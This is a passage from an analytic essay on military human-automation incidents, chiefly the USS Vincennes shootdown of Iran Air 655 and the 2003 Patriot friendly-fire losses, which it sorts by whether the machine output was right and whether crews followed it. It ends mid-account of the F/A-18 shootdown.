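# When the Machine Is Right and the Crew Wrong, and When the Machine Is Wrong and the Crew Follows: Military Incidents Compared

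## Sorting incidents by whether the machine was right and what the crew did

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain it was descending towards the ship.

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot's software had classified both aircraft as incoming missiles, and the crews acted on the classification.

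On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

People cannot do air defence or missile warning unaided, because the object is usually too far away to see and may be closing at several miles a minute. Crews therefore rely on a computer's interpretation of radar echoes, radio replies or infrared light. Militaries have kept a person somewhere in the process, expecting that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Petrov caught one, but the Patriot crews did not, and aboard Vincennes it was the crew, not the machine, that got the altitude wrong. Any lesson about trusting machines drawn from one of these incidents conflicts with another, so it is useful to sort them first.

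### From sensor to firing decision

An object in the sky passes through several stages before anyone fires at it, and the output of each stage can be right or wrong. Flight 655 is a useful example because Vincennes recorded its system data on tape. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the sensor reading came at about 06:47 Greenwich time, when the ship's radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. Seconds later the system opened a track, its running record of one detected object, and numbered it 4131. The ship also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Flight 655 answered 6760, in a mode that civil aircraft use and military aircraft can use too.

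The next step was classification, in which a system or a crew labels a track. An operator entered this one as "unknown, assumed enemy", the standing designation for tracks coming out of Iran, and a colleague then announced it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

Each operator could call up a track's course, speed, altitude and IFF code on a console. The captain and his senior officers also had four large screens, 42 inches square, that showed every track's position and label. The screens could not show altitude in real time, so the captain heard it mostly from people speaking over an internal circuit. These spoken reports were another stage in the process, and the altitude error arose there. The captain turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and his missiles struck about forty seconds later.

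### What the three systems did, and where people took over

Aegis, the combat system aboard Vincennes, combines a long-range radar with computers that follow many tracks at once and share them with other ships. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists settings in which Aegis can label a track, and even fire at it, with no human action. On the day of the shootdown, people labeled the track and fired at it, and Aegis in effect supplied only the track and its data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

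Patriot went a stage further, with software that classified each track from its flight profile, IFF reply and other data, and put a symbol on the screen. The US Army began developing the system in the 1960s against aircraft and later gave it the ability to intercept missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* explains that a ground radar detects and identifies targets, a control station manages the launch, and the interceptor flies to a calculated point, using its own radar for the final approach. In Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that the batteries had no air-defence role, though they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radar emissions.

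After that, people took part in the decision to fire, and how much they had to do depended on the mode. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

Oko, the Soviet system, had no weapon attached. Its satellites watched American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, so that Moscow would learn of an attack before ground radars could detect the warheads. Computers on the ground turned the signal into a launch report, which the duty officer assessed before passing his judgement up the chain of command. Petrov had no engagement authority, meaning the right to decide to fire a weapon, but he controlled the advice that reached the people who had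 it.

### The grid

We can first sort incidents by whether the machine output was right and whether people followed it. "Machine output" means what the system shows or reports at a named stage. People follow the output when they act as it implies, whether or not anyone checked it.

| | People followed the output | People departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Patriot against nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, 2003 | Misreading: USS Vincennes, 1988. Dismissal: the radar warning before Pearl Harbor, 1941 |
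| **Output wrong** | Patriot against the Tornado and the F/A-18, 2003 | Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 |

The definition of following deliberately covers any amount of effort by the crew. Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on how much the crew did. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes a launch that happened automatically, seconds after a commander responded to the false alert by ordering launchers to ready. Brookings, drawing on a Center for Naval Analyses report, describes an operator who approved the system's recommendation without examining it. The two accounts can hardly both be exact, and the difference matters a good deal for design. The incident's place in the grid is the same either way, because in both accounts the people did what the classification called for.

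The upper right box holds two failures that have little in common. Misreading is believing or reporting something other than what the machine shows, without knowing it. Dismissal is knowingly setting the output aside as false or unimportant. Dismissal occurred on the morning of 7 December 1941, when an American radar station on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor. The officer who took the call told the operators not to worry about it, because he was expecting American bombers. Vincennes was a case of misreading. Its captain did not know that his ship's data contradicted what he was hearing, so he could not weigh one against the other. Urging him to trust Aegis more would not have helped, because he thought the altitude reports came from it.

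Petrov also dismissed an alarm. He falls in a different cell of the grid from the officer on Oahu only because his alarm was false.

The upper left box should contain by far the most incidents, but people have written the least about it. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot engaged all nine, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. Its public summary covers these engagements in one paragraph and discusses whether the interceptors worked, but not how the crews reached their decisions. By contrast, the losses of friendly aircraft led to a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, US Army and Air Force investigations, and a separate Army Research Laboratory study of human performance.

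That imbalance limits what anyone can infer from a collection of incidents. The laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in the war, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine missiles. As a share of the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew, the same two aircraft come to about one in 20,000. Every time a battery correctly left a friendly aircraft alone, people were also following a right output, but no board investigates those cases. And as long as the system is right, a crew that approves whatever it recommends looks exactly like a careful crew.

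### The coding rule

To classify each incident, we identify the stage whose output is in question and check that output against what investigators later established. We judge the people involved by the information available to them at the time.

Each incident's entry should name the stage being judged, because a machine can be right at one stage and wrong at the next. Patriot's radar detected a real object that was descending in the battery's direction and gave no IFF reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, and its descent met criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Patriot was right about the detection but wrong to classify the aircraft as a missile, and its crew acted on the classification. Oko's sensors also registered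 real light, probably sunlight reflecting off high cloud, which the system misclassified as a launch.

For Vincennes, the relevant stage is the track data. Aegis correctly recorded a continuous climb and the code 6760, but neither amounts to identifying the aircraft as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues give a common account in which Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew failed to recognise this. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation does not support that account. In Crowe's reading, the sensors gave no clear sign that the contact was *not* an F-14.

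The last part of the rule guards against hindsight, but it is a little stricter than the standard Crowe used. Crowe judged the captain by "what was in his mind at the time", whereas the rule counts the information available to him, which can be more. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, pointed out that the captain's air-warfare adviser had a console directly in front of him, and that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. The captain could check far less, because he was running a gun battle against small boats and had under a minute for the final decision.

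The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They saw a symbol that meant an anti-radiation missile and received no IFF reply. The equipment that would have given them a wider view of the airspace was still on its way from the United States. Recording that they followed a wrong output describes what they did without settling whether they should have known better. Even under this rule, some incidents fit more than one category because the machine and the crew were each partly wrong.

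### Automation bias, misuse and disuse

Psychologists who study automation already had terms for much of this. Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the phrase, described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's incorrect alert or instruction.

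Konaev and colleagues report a simulator experiment that tested 25 pilots for both kinds of error. The pilots missed 55 per cent of the automation failures, such as a wrongly loaded altitude clearance. When a false alert announced an engine fire, all of them shut the engine down, although its other readings were normal. A single staged fire is weak evidence of how often pilots err in general, but it is a strong demonstration that they can follow a false alert even when other readings contradict it.

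Errors of commission and omission both belong in the lower left box, where the machine is wrong and people follow it. The machine gives a false alarm in an error of commission and fails to give a needed warning in an error of omission. The Patriot shootdowns were errors of commission.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed a wider vocabulary that distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, which they trace most often to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The grid leaves out abuse because it happens long before the incident.

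*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives civilian examples. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers are an example of disuse.

It is tempting to lay these terms over the grid, with misuse as "wrong and followed" and disuse as "right but departed from". Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, come close to doing so. They describe an experiment in which people saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. A computer aid gave its verdict before they answered. Misuse was the probability of a human error given that the aid was wrong, and disuse the probability of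 a human error given that the aid was right:

- misuse = P(error | aid wrong) = 0.27
- disuse = P(error | aid right) = 0.13

In related experiments, participants received the aid's verdict only after giving their own answers. They then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine a small reward. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent chose their own.

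The formula works in that laboratory because the person sees the aid's verdict directly. The word "present" or "absent" appears on the screen with a coloured circle, so someone who goes against a correct verdict has almost certainly seen it and overruled it. Aboard Vincennes, consoles, a voice circuit and several people came between the person and the aid. The formula would still score the shootdown as disuse, and Kahn and colleagues in effect do the same by presenting it as a bias against the automation.

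Misuse is easy to rule out. Aegis never produced a false altitude for anyone to rely on, and U.S. Department of Defense investigators thought the captain might not have fired if the system had been his only source of information. The military IFF code behind the F-14 report was a real reading, probably from another aircraft on the ground, but an operator attached it to the wrong track.

Disuse is easier to argue, but it requires the broadest reading of "neglect". The captain's adviser did neglect the console in front of him, and testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". But he was relying on colleagues whose job was to read the same data, and he said he had no reason to doubt them. Nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone aboard thought Aegis was wrong. Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual to show that the Navy was wary of its own equipment,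 but the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown. According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigators, the task force commander approved the engagement by radio partly because he had confidence in Aegis.

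## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct radar data, false report

The crew of Vincennes wrongly came to believe that Flight 655 was an F-14 and, about three minutes later, that it was descending towards them. These beliefs came from different equipment and different kinds of mistake, so they need separate explanations.

Most of the evidence comes from the investigation that Rear Admiral William Fogarty finished within four weeks of the shootdown, and from the endorsements by General Crist and Admiral Crowe. Analysts at a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted altitudes, speeds and IFF codes from the ship's tapes, along with the buttons that most operators pressed. The ship also recorded its radio warnings but, as Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, not what the crew said over the internal circuits. Investigators had to rely on memory for the words that mattered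 most, the ones the captain heard. The analysts also could not recover what the captain and his air-warfare adviser had called up on their own displays.

### The seven minutes

The table compares the data that U.S. Department of Defense investigators took from the tapes with what people said and did. Words marked "radio" come from a recording, and those marked "recalled" come from testimony. Times are in Greenwich Mean Time and distances are in nautical miles.

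| Time | Aegis data | What people said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles, 900 feet, code 6760 | Recalled: talk of an Iranian fighter taking off |
| 0649 | Climbing, from 2,500 feet at 0648 to 6,160 feet at 0650 | Radio: first warning, giving the altitude as 4,000 feet |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, code 6760 only | Recalled: a military code and a "possible F-14" |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Radio: warning to an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet |
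| 0652 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Radio: warning to an aircraft at 10,000 feet |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet; later 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Recalled: altitude falling, from about 06:53:45 |
| 06:54:00 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Recalled: descending, at about 445 knots |
| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
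| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

Up to 0652, the recorded warnings match the radar data. Someone in the ship's combat information center was reading a rising altitude aloud to the aircraft while others there were treating it as an attacker. Fogarty concluded that the altitudes passed to the captain were also correct until about 06:53:45. If so, the captain first heard the false report about twenty seconds before he turned the firing key.

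He had other things to attend to, because the ship had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 0643. At 0650 a round jammed in the forward gun, so the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to bring the after gun to bear. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks and consoles.

### The F-14 label

Flight 655 answered IFF queries throughout in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share. Aegis queried each air track about once a minute and attached the replies to the track. Flight 655's track never had a reply in Mode II, the military mode.

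The identification supervisor, however, also had a separate unit called a remote control indicator, which displayed replies from the airspace its range gate covered. When an operator selected a track, the gate moved to the track's position at that moment but did not follow it afterwards. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the airliner flew several miles towards the ship, while the gate probably stayed on the airfield.

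Bandar Abbas was both a civil and a military airfield, and Iran had at least one F-14, about six F-4s and a C-130 transport there. Atmospheric conditions that morning trapped radio signals near the surface and carried them much farther than usual, so a reply from an aircraft on the ground could have reached the ship. Fogarty's team could not establish which aircraft sent it. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it fits the weather and the settings on the supervisor's console.

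The unit showed Mode II, code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. At about 0650 the supervisor announced the code and a possible F-14. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, queried the track again and got only Mode III. According to Crist, the ship received the military code only once. The second query was a fair check on the first, but its result did not seem to contradict it, because Iranian military aircraft had been seen answering in every mode and following civil air routes. Two colleagues also remembered seeing 1100 on their displays, although Aegis had no such code for the track.

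The label then spread quickly. An operator typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen, the coordinator passed it to other ships, and the captain's adviser radioed the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was inbound. Crist thought entering the label into the system had turned it into an "authoritative identification". Some of the crew already believed the ship's signals-intelligence team had reported an F-14 at take-off. Fogarty thought the team probably had made that report, but the team's operator denied it.

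The crew had two chances to catch the mistake. The supervisor checked the airline schedule when the track first appeared, but the flight was 27 minutes late. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a short account by the Navy's history director, adds that the room was dark and that a time zone difference made the schedule harder to use. Then, at about 0651, an officer who had watched the track's slow climb stood up and told the captain "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up on the warning.

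### The altitude report

The coordinator was also the main source of the altitude error. As the aircraft came within 15 miles, he used every gap on the command circuit to call out updates, because he feared that the gun battle was distracting the senior officers. By the end he was shouting. According to Crist, the coordinator reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile. His console would have shown the altitude rising steadily, so Crist concluded that he could not have been reading from it.

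Fogarty suggested a simple mix-up of range and altitude. The coordinator might have called out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or he might have misread his console and swapped the two numbers. Reading miles as thousands of feet would make an approaching aircraft seem to descend 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator's testimony fits this fairly well. He remembered 11,000 feet at 15 miles, no change until 11 miles, and 10,000 feet at 10 miles.

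The better-known explanation is scenario fulfillment, in which people unconsciously distort new information to fit a course of events they already expect. Fogarty took the idea from Navy medical specialists he consulted about why the testimony differed from the tapes. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that holiday weekend, Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft was coming straight at them without answering. That expectation would explain why the error made the aircraft seem more dangerous. This explanation is much harder to test than a swapped number, because the tapes don't record what people expected to see. The two explanations are also compatible, because a person who expects a dive is less likely to notice that he has read the wrong figure.

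Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, rejected the diagnosis because five people at five consoles had described a descent. According to Roberts, Rogers raised this with the medical team, which replied that it was "highly implausible" that so many experienced people would share one distortion. The reply weakens Fogarty's explanation, since he had relied on medical advice for it. Five psychologists told Congress in October 1988 that stress and complex technology had contributed, but they relied on Fogarty's report and its endorsements, so their testimony does not corroborate it.

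Rogers's argument depends on the five having reached their beliefs separately, and Crowe doubted that they had. The altitudes they remembered give some reason to share his doubt. Several people recalled about 7,800 feet at or just before the launch. Aegis did record that altitude for Flight 655, but about 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling. Fogarty used this to explain one supervisor's recollection, and it could explain others. The ship's message later that day also gave 7,800 feet and descending. The crew had three days to settle on a common version before investigators began their interviews on 6 July.

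Rogers's reorganisation of the watch before entering the Gulf may help explain why nobody corrected the coordinator at the time. He had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him as adviser and put a less experienced officer in charge of coordinating the ship's air defence. The adviser also had to handle the radio to the task force commander, which Fogarty thought left him less able to judge the track for himself. Crist thought the reorganisation had removed a second check on the operators' reports. The petty officer, who regarded the new air-defence officer as weak, in effect took the lead.

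The tapes provide evidence of the strain that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The air-defence officer pressed the wrong button five times when the system prompted him to select a weapon. The adviser accepted the shouted reports and passed them to Rogers as fact without checking the readout at his own position.

### Whether the crew looked up the wrong track

Rogers preferred an explanation in which nobody misperceived anything. Vincennes first shared the airliner's track with other ships as number 4474, over a data link called Link 11. The frigate USS Sides had shared a track for the same aircraft as number 4131. The system on Vincennes matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. Three minutes later the British warship HMS Manchester joined the link, and 4474 reappeared on a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, at least 100 miles to the south-east.

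Cox accepts that this caused the confusion. In his account, Rogers asked about track 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of an American jet returning to its carrier. Dotterway's master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), used scatter plots and regression to compare the altitudes and speeds that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes, and concluded that the results supported Rogers.

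The best evidence for a track-number mix-up is the speed. At 0652 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the tape shows it at 448 knots. Witnesses remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for an airliner that Aegis was tracking at about 380. Fogarty dismissed a mix-up because he found that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. That does not fully answer the argument, because Rogers's version only requires somebody to have used the old number after it had passed to another aircraft.

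The hypothesis explains the coordinator's reports less well. An operator who selected a track saw its range and bearing beside its altitude. Track 4474 was 110 miles away in another direction, while the coordinator was calling ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles. He also remembered the number changing to 4131 well before the reported descent. The timing doesn't fit either. The system dropped 4474 again forty seconds after the operator had selected it, no later than about 06:53:40. By Fogarty's estimate, the false altitude reports to the captain began a few seconds after that.

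Dotterway's method cannot overcome these difficulties. She worked from unclassified records and interviews with Rogers, so half of her data consists of the disputed memories. Roberts presents the hypothesis sympathetically, but she was Dotterway's thesis adviser and is therefore not an independent supporter. Roberts also doubts that anyone will ever know for certain.

Confusion between the numbers may well explain the remembered speed. It could also explain an early remark about falling altitude, since two operators placed the start of the descent at about 0652, when 4474 was still in the system. If Rogers is right, Aegis still had correct data on both aircraft. The fault would lie in a numbering scheme that allowed a discarded number to be reused for a different aircraft within minutes, so the designers would share more of the blame for the misreading.

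### What Aegis did not show

The machine was arguably only partly right. Its data on the track were accurate, but Aegis could not identify the aircraft and did not show the captain what it was doing, and he needed to know both. Radar operators could not judge a contact's size, so nothing on their screens distinguished an Airbus from a fighter less than half as long.

The large screens did not show live altitude, so Rogers could see it only on the small readout at his console. He did not normally use the readout, because he considered his operators better trained to read it. The large screen in front of his adviser showed the civil air route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was well inside the corridor, a little over three miles from its centre. Rogers treated this position as evidence that the aircraft was not an airliner, because the airliners he had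 seen before kept to the centre line.

These are defects, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended work on the displays. However, they were defects of omission, and the machine reported nothing false about the track. The omissions explain why Rogers depended on other people to tell him the altitude. But the coordinator and the adviser both had the correct figure available at their own consoles, so the omissions do not explain the coordinator's error or the adviser's failure to catch it.

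### Whether the false report caused the shot

Crowe and Crist read the same evidence but disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely that altitude alone had settled the issue. An aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship, and Rogers had very little time left. Crist thought the adviser's last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's view was closer to Crist's. He called altitude one of the most useful indicators that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

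Their disagreement is partly about time. Crist described the adviser telling Rogers of a descent and a turn into an attack profile during the last minute and forty seconds. Crowe allowed only 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of falling altitude and the decision to fire. The coordinator testified that he first reported a descent at 11 miles. At its recorded speed, the airliner reached that range at about 06:54:10, seconds after Rogers had turned the key. This does not prove that the report came too late, because the recorded ranges are rounded and the coordinator's memory may be wrong. Rogers remembered hearing about the descent before he fired. But it would be unwise to assume that he had a minute and a half to absorb the report.

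Rogers was already considering firing before he heard that the aircraft was descending. At 0651 his ship told the task force commander that it intended to engage at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and the altitudes he was hearing then were correct. When the aircraft reached 20 miles he held back, because the ship had detected no radar emissions of the kind a fighter might give off. By the time he fired, he was hearing that the aircraft was diving, and it was close to the 10-mile range inside which his missiles became less effective. Either could have led him to fire, but because they came together, it is impossible to tell from the record whether one or both did.

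The F-14 label probably mattered less. Crowe argued that without it, the track would have kept the standing designation "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew would have behaved in much the same way. Most of the sixteen grounds Fogarty listed for the decision involve neither the military code nor the reported descent. They include the joint airfield, the unanswered warnings, the aircraft's direct course towards the ship and the memory of an Iraqi aircraft's attack on the American frigate USS Stark the year before. Crist evidently thought the "assumed enemy" designation was part of the problem, since he ordered a correction to the instruction that applied it to every track from Iran.

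Crowe's argument is less convincing about altitude. The rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before firing, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Because "assumed enemy" was a guess about who was flying, altitude mattered as evidence of what the pilot meant to do. A steady climb away from an airport was one of the few signs that the aircraft was not hostile. If Rogers had known it was climbing, he might still have fired, but he would have had a weaker case for hostile intent.

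### The view from USS Sides

USS Sides, about 18 miles away, is the nearest thing to a comparison. The frigate shared tracks with Vincennes over Link 11, so her captain, Commander David Carlson, saw the same aircraft under the same track number. He had also been told that it was an F-14. In an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Carlson describes glancing at the console, seeing about 3,000 feet and 350 knots, and asking whether the aircraft was emitting anything, which it was not. He ordered his crew to point a fire-control radar at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but it did not react. When he looked at the console again, the aircraft had climbed. He told his officers that it was no threat, because it was slow, climbing and silent, and there was no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship.

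Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner. By Carlson's own account, he still believed it was a fighter but judged it harmless, partly because of its altitude, which he had right. This counts in favour of Crist's view. Carlson also looked at the altitude himself, whereas Rogers left that to others.

The comparison is limited because the aircraft was crossing ahead of Sides but flying straight at Vincennes, and Carlson was not in a gunfight. He also publicly criticised the cruiser, which other crews nicknamed "Robo Cruiser", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, so his later descriptions of Rogers deserve some caution. His judgement about the aircraft does not depend on those descriptions, because Fogarty's timeline of July 1988 already includes it.

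Communication also failed aboard Sides. Some of the ship's operators correctly recognised the civil code and took the flight for one that regularly carried pilgrims. Two of them said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson, the captain, learned of their conclusion only after the missiles had struck.

### The claim that the crew trusted Aegis too much

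Some later writers present the shootdown as a case of automation bias. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. She groups the incident with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

The tapes contradict this on the central point. Aegis held only the code 6760 for the track, and people supplied every hostile label. Investigators listed an automatic rule for marking tracks as assumed enemy, but it applied only to objects above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and Flight 655 never came near either figure. The crew could hardly have trusted Aegis too much on altitude, since the captain acted on the opposite of what it showed.

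The first public account of the shootdown may have encouraged the mistaken belief that the ship's sensors had reported a diving fighter. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's early statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the ship tracked the plane at more than 500 miles an hour, that it was diving, and that electronic indications marked it as an F-14. The speed matches the 445 knots (about 512 miles an hour) in the ship's own report, not the figure on the tapes.

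Kania's argument is more convincing if it is limited to the F-14 label. Automation bias may have helped that label persist, but it played no part in the altitude error. The identification supervisor treated one brief reading on a secondary unit as proof of an F-14, although Crowe regarded a Mode II code as only one piece of the puzzle. The supervisor thus gave a machine's output more weight than it warranted. Once someone had typed the label into the system, others saw it on an Aegis display that did not distinguish a colleague's guess from a sensor reading.

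Trust in Aegis did play a role further from the consoles. The task force commander had no usable live data link and could not check the track himself, so he relied on his confidence in the system and in Rogers. Carlson had the data and thought Rogers was making a mistake. He went through his reasons again, then thought that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something he did not. Vincennes fired while he was still trying to work out where he had gone wrong. He told the Naval Institute's interviewer that he took some responsibility for not having called Rogers and pressed for a second look.

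## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: false classifications followed

The crew of Vincennes misreported correct radar data, whereas in Iraq fifteen years later people acted on false missile reports from Patriot's software. Neither the Tornado nor the F/A-18 shootdown exactly fits the story writers often tell about both, that the crews trusted a computer too much. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and they chose to fire, which their rules allowed. It is not clear that anyone decided to fire on the F/A-18.

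### How a Tornado came to match a missile

At 02:48 Kuwait time on 23 March 2003 (23:48 GMT on 22 March), two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet, instantly killing its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles, but its computer also compared tracks with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria included a track's flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the RAF board of inquiry thought that the criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and that they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

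ZG710's flight path met the criteria as the aircraft began descending towards the airfield, but the classification also depended on its failure to reply to identification signals. The board concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

Ground crew had tested ZG710's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked his switches at the right times. An RAF Regiment missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had responded to any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a type of power supply failure that did not set off the cockpit warning.

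Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes at the battery. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but how much it mattered depends on what had failed in the aircraft, because a transponder without power would not have answered in Mode 1 either. McCarthy (2013) makes the more general point in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

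Failure to answer an identification query was also poor evidence that an aircraft was hostile, because friendly aircraft fairly often failed to answer. Patriot's criteria still treated it as suspicious, though the Army had reason to know of the problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) covers a briefing by the Army's lessons-learned centre, which rated electronic identification as having "low reliability". In earlier exercises in the region, too few aircraft had identified themselves successfully, and transponders had jammed when too many systems queried them at once. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode 4 after similar results in many training exercises.

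### Why the crew fired

The crew queried the track to check the symbol and got no answer. But the missing reply had already helped to produce the symbol, so a second silence told them almost nothing new. They needed independent evidence to test the classification. Some was available, because the other Tornado's IFF was working, according to an analysis on The Cove, an Australian Army website. A crew that knew a pair of aircraft was returning might have guessed what the silent track was.

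The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still in transit, so they had no data link and could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also suspected that their isolation had made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain.

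The British summary calls this situation "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not that it fired automatically. Government Executive quotes the Army briefing's advice to avoid "autonomous fire units" as advice against automatic mode, but the phrase could equally well refer to units cut off from headquarters.

Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which made this crew more likely to fire. The crew had completed its training, but the instruction had concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms, so they had little preparation for judging whether that night's alarm was false.

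The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to an inquiry that had statements from American witnesses. The Cove puts three minutes between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft, which leaves room for a decision of that length. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, but in a passing remark about how fast Patriot decisions can be, so the inquiry's figure is better. The crew needed to hurry only if the classification was right, and the aircraft was in fact a Tornado coming in to land.

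According to the board, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as its flight path changed. Waiting could therefore have prevented the error without better equipment or any particular suspicion of the software. But the crew did not know that the symbol was likely to change, and a real missile could have destroyed their radar and killed them while they waited. The war was in its first days, and Iraq was firing ballistic missiles at Kuwait. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems in the whole war, but this became clear only later.

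Airspace planning had also left the Tornado exposed. ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. Some early press accounts, including Government Executive's, reported that the Tornado had missed a zone reserved for friendly aircraft, but the board did not list any such error by the aircrew among the causes of the shootdown.

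### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The radar and computer would still detect, classify and select targets, but no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to ready.

The arrangement failed on 2 April, when two F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on US Central Command's summary of its investigation. The crew of one Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, where staff also designated the track a missile. Seconds later the crew of another battery, nearer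 the front, also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that it was coming at them.

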